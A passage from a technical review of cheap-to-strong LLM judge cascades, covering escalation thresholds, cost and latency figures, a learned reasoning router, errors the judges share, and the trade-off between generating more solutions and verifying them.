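| PPE, 400 pairs | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench with Claude's answers, 170 pairs | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The first two rows come from one test on 1,610 held-out pairs. The test used τ = 0.9, which the lenient rule had chosen in advance from 96 other pairs. Overall, the cascade escalated 31% of the pairs and beat GPT-6 by 0.9 points for 41% of GPT-6's fee. The gain came entirely from RewardBench, where GPT-6's lead over JEV had grown after people corrected some of the labels. The cascade may therefore have only matched GPT-6.

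The last two rows come from a live test on new workloads, chosen because JEV was weak on them. Under the stricter rule, the thresholds were 0.95 and 0.99, each set from 100 labeled pairs. The cascade escalated 74% of the pairs, matched GPT-6's accuracy and saved a quarter of the fee. On the Claude answers it saved only 9%, so using GPT-6 alone would be reasonable there.

Thresholds chosen for one mix of problems can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge, the lenient rule gave a threshold of τ = 0.7. That cascade scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 labeled pairs.

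In a cascade, the first judge's confidence matters more than its price. When GPT-4.1 mini replaced JEV as the judge before GPT-6, the cascade could accept only 48% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on RewardBench and 8% on JudgeBench, so it cost 62% and 98% as much, respectively, as using GPT-6 alone.

#### Working out the cost

Every item pays for the cheap judge, and escalated items also pay for the stronger one. With average fees of $0.044 for JEV and $12.182 for GPT-6 per 1,000 judgments, and 31% escalated, 1,000 judgments should cost

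$0.044 + 0.31 × $12.182 = $3.82,

which is 31% of GPT-6's fee. The measured figure was 41%. Part of the difference is that JEV judges each pair twice, but this raises the estimate only to $3.86, or 32%.

Most of the difference arises because the escalated pairs cost more than average. The fee ratios in the table imply that JudgeBench made up 17% of the pairs but about 37% of GPT-6's bill, so a JudgeBench pair cost nearly three times as much as a RewardBench pair. JEV also escalated JudgeBench pairs most often. Within each benchmark, the fee share was only about two points above the escalation rate. A budget should therefore use the stronger judge's average fee for the items that will be escalated to it.

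The choice of stronger judge matters too. GPT-5.6 is a tougher baseline than GPT-6 because it scored 91.1% on the 4,850 public judgments at half the fee. A cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 with τ = 0.9 scored 91.2% at 17% of GPT-6's fee, but Li and colleagues measured this on the same items they used to explore thresholds.

Escalation saves less time than money on hard workloads, because both judges have to process an escalated item, one after the other. In a live rerun of 510 of the held-out pairs, the median response took 0.27 seconds with the cascade and 2.10 seconds with GPT-6 alone. On the two new workloads, the medians were 1.87 and 1.91 seconds.

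### Routing to Claude Opus

Subramanian tested the same idea using Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning as the stronger judge. For each benchmark, Subramanian used 30% of the prompts to choose the lowest threshold that kept accuracy within one point of Opus's, then tested that threshold on the rest.

| First judge and benchmark | Escalated | Accuracy with escalation | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV, LLMBar | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
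| pplx-decider, LLMBar | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| JEV, JudgeBench | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| pplx-decider, JudgeBench | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% |

On LLMBar, the two cascades cost 15% and 21% of what Opus would have cost alone. On JudgeBench, both missed the one-point target, although they had met it on the prompts used to set the threshold.

A weak first judge saved much less. With Kev-4B, the cascade had to escalate 80% of LLMBar items to come within a point of Opus. On RewardBench 2, Kev-4B's threshold escalated only 16% of items, and accuracy fell 17 points short because the 78 items used to set the threshold happened to be easier than the test items. JEV's threshold on the same benchmark escalated nothing. Subramanian concludes that setting a threshold takes a few hundred labeled items from the target workload, more than the 100 that Li and colleagues suggest. The rule in these tests allowed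 no margin for chance, so using the lower confidence bound might have avoided some of the failures.

### Learning when to switch reasoning on

A system can also decide, before any judge has given a verdict, whether to use reasoning. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues train a small network, RACER, to do this for a single model. RACER takes an embedding (a numerical summary) of the question and both answers, and outputs the probability of using reasoning mode.

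The training maximises accuracy under a limit on average cost. Future questions may be harder or more expensive to judge than the training examples, so the method plans for an unfavourable mix of them. If π is the routing rule and ρ is a possible mix of examples, the objective is

maximise over π: min accuracy(π, ρ), subject to max cost(π, ρ) ≤ C.

The minimum and maximum cover every mix close enough to the training data in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The rule should be as accurate as possible on the nearby mix where its accuracy is lowest, and stay within budget on the nearby mix where its cost is highest.

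In practice, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It judges a batch of examples using the current routing rule.
2. It gives more weight to wrong verdicts when measuring accuracy, and to expensive verdicts when measuring cost.
3. It updates the rule, along with a penalty on spending that enforces the budget.

Reweighting the training data protects against a change in the proportions of known kinds of problem, but it adds no new examples, so it can't prepare the router for a kind that is missing from the data.

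Zhang and colleagues trained it on 40,000 labeled pairs and tested it on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The next table gives each method's average accuracy and actual cost under a budget of four times the cost of judging without reasoning. The other three methods are earlier routers.

| Router | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench-KNN | 71.3% at 2.6× | 84.1% at 2.5× | 86.8% at 2.6× |
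| RouteLLM-MF | 69.4% at 3.8× | 84.7% at 3.4× | 88.2% at 4.1× |
| M-IRT | 71.6% at 3.4× | 84.3% at 2.7× | 88.9% at 3.4× |
| RACER | 72.2% at 3.6× | 85.8% at 3.4× | 90.0% at 3.9× |

RACER was the most accurate method with every model, beating the next best by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Some of that lead may come from using more of the budget. The comparison with RouteLLM-MF on the 4B model best controls for this, because both methods cost 3.4 times as much as direct judging, and RACER still led by 1.1 points. On data like its training set, RACER matched the accuracy of using reasoning for every item at about half the cost.

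In separate tests of the two safeguards, planning for low accuracy gave the best results when the test questions were cheaper to judge than the training questions. When they were more expensive, planning for high cost kept spending within the limit but reduced accuracy. The paper doesn't compare RACER with escalation by confidence, which needs about a hundred labels rather than RACER's tens of thousands and is easier to try first.

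### When both judges make the same mistake

Escalation can't correct a confident error, because only low-confidence verdicts go to the stronger judge. On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate, a JEV cascade with a confidence threshold of τ = 0.9 scored one point below GPT-6. Raising the threshold to 0.99 closed the gap but escalated 76% of the pairs. For open-ended prose with no evidence to check against, no threshold helped.

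Sending confident errors to the stronger judge may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that three low-priced language models repeated 96.0% of JEV's most confident errors on graded scales, compared with about 50% expected if their mistakes were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8%.

A cascade can beat its stronger judge only on items where it accepts the cheap judge's verdict and the cheap judge alone is right. Such items are few because the judges share errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch replayed the recorded verdicts as cascades on nine sets of human-rated material, the best cascade starting with JEV beat the best single judge by 1.5 points, and six of the nine scored below that judge. Even choosing thresholds using the test answers raised the largest gain only to 2.0 points. But on seven of the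 nine sets, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

Some of the shared errors may be disputed labels. On material with several raters, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. Escalation is therefore more useful for checking correctness than for applying loosely defined rubrics, and it is worth measuring how many of the cheap judge's errors the stronger one fixes.

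### More candidates or more checks

When a verifier chooses among several candidates, a budget can pay for more candidates or for more checks of each one. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two with one model as both solver and verifier. With S solutions, V written checks per solution, and checks λ times as long as solutions, the cost is

C = S × (1 + λV).

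Their trained verifiers had λ = 2, so generating eight solutions and checking each one 32 times took 8 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 520 units of compute. The same compute could generate 520 unchecked solutions, from which the system could take the most common answer.

At equal compute, voting was better than checking solutions with a verifier until the budget became large. Checking looks efficient when the two methods are compared using equal numbers of solutions. The table shows how much compute the verifier needed relative to voting.

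| Model and problems | To match voting | To beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained verifier, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained verifier, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted, GPQA Diamond | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The tests used 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA Diamond, so the smaller gains amount to two or three problems. Checking helped more on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote. On AIME 2024, the trained Llama verifier was nearly twice as accurate as voting, but used 256 times the compute. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so any compute beyond that has to be used for something other than more votes.

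Once checking is worthwhile, the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution should both grow with the budget, with solutions growing faster. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions rose in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution to C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the budget, that means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

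These figures are for long written checks by models from 2024 and early 2025. A better verifier lowers the break-even point, and a trained verifier matched the accuracy of a prompted one with up to 16 times less compute. Voting requires answers that a program can match, which rules out most proofs and essays.

Verifiers that return a score without writing a check use little compute per candidate. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), weighting each vote by such a score beat plain voting by 2.2% to 5.6% with 2 to 128 candidates. Picking the single highest-scoring candidate soon stopped improving as candidates were added, and eventually got worse. For problems with short final answers, a score-weighted vote is therefore a sensible default before spending compute on written checks.

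A system can also make these choices one at a time. *CoBa* (2026) describes a controller that, after each step, can sample another solution, call a verifier that uses little compute or one that uses more, or stop. Its experiments compare fixed policies of this kind.

The verification budget could instead go to the solver. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), which studies when to use extra compute on a finished answer, found that its most important baseline was a larger reasoning budget for the initial answer. It also recommends reporting how often a method replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, since a rise in average accuracy can hide these errors.
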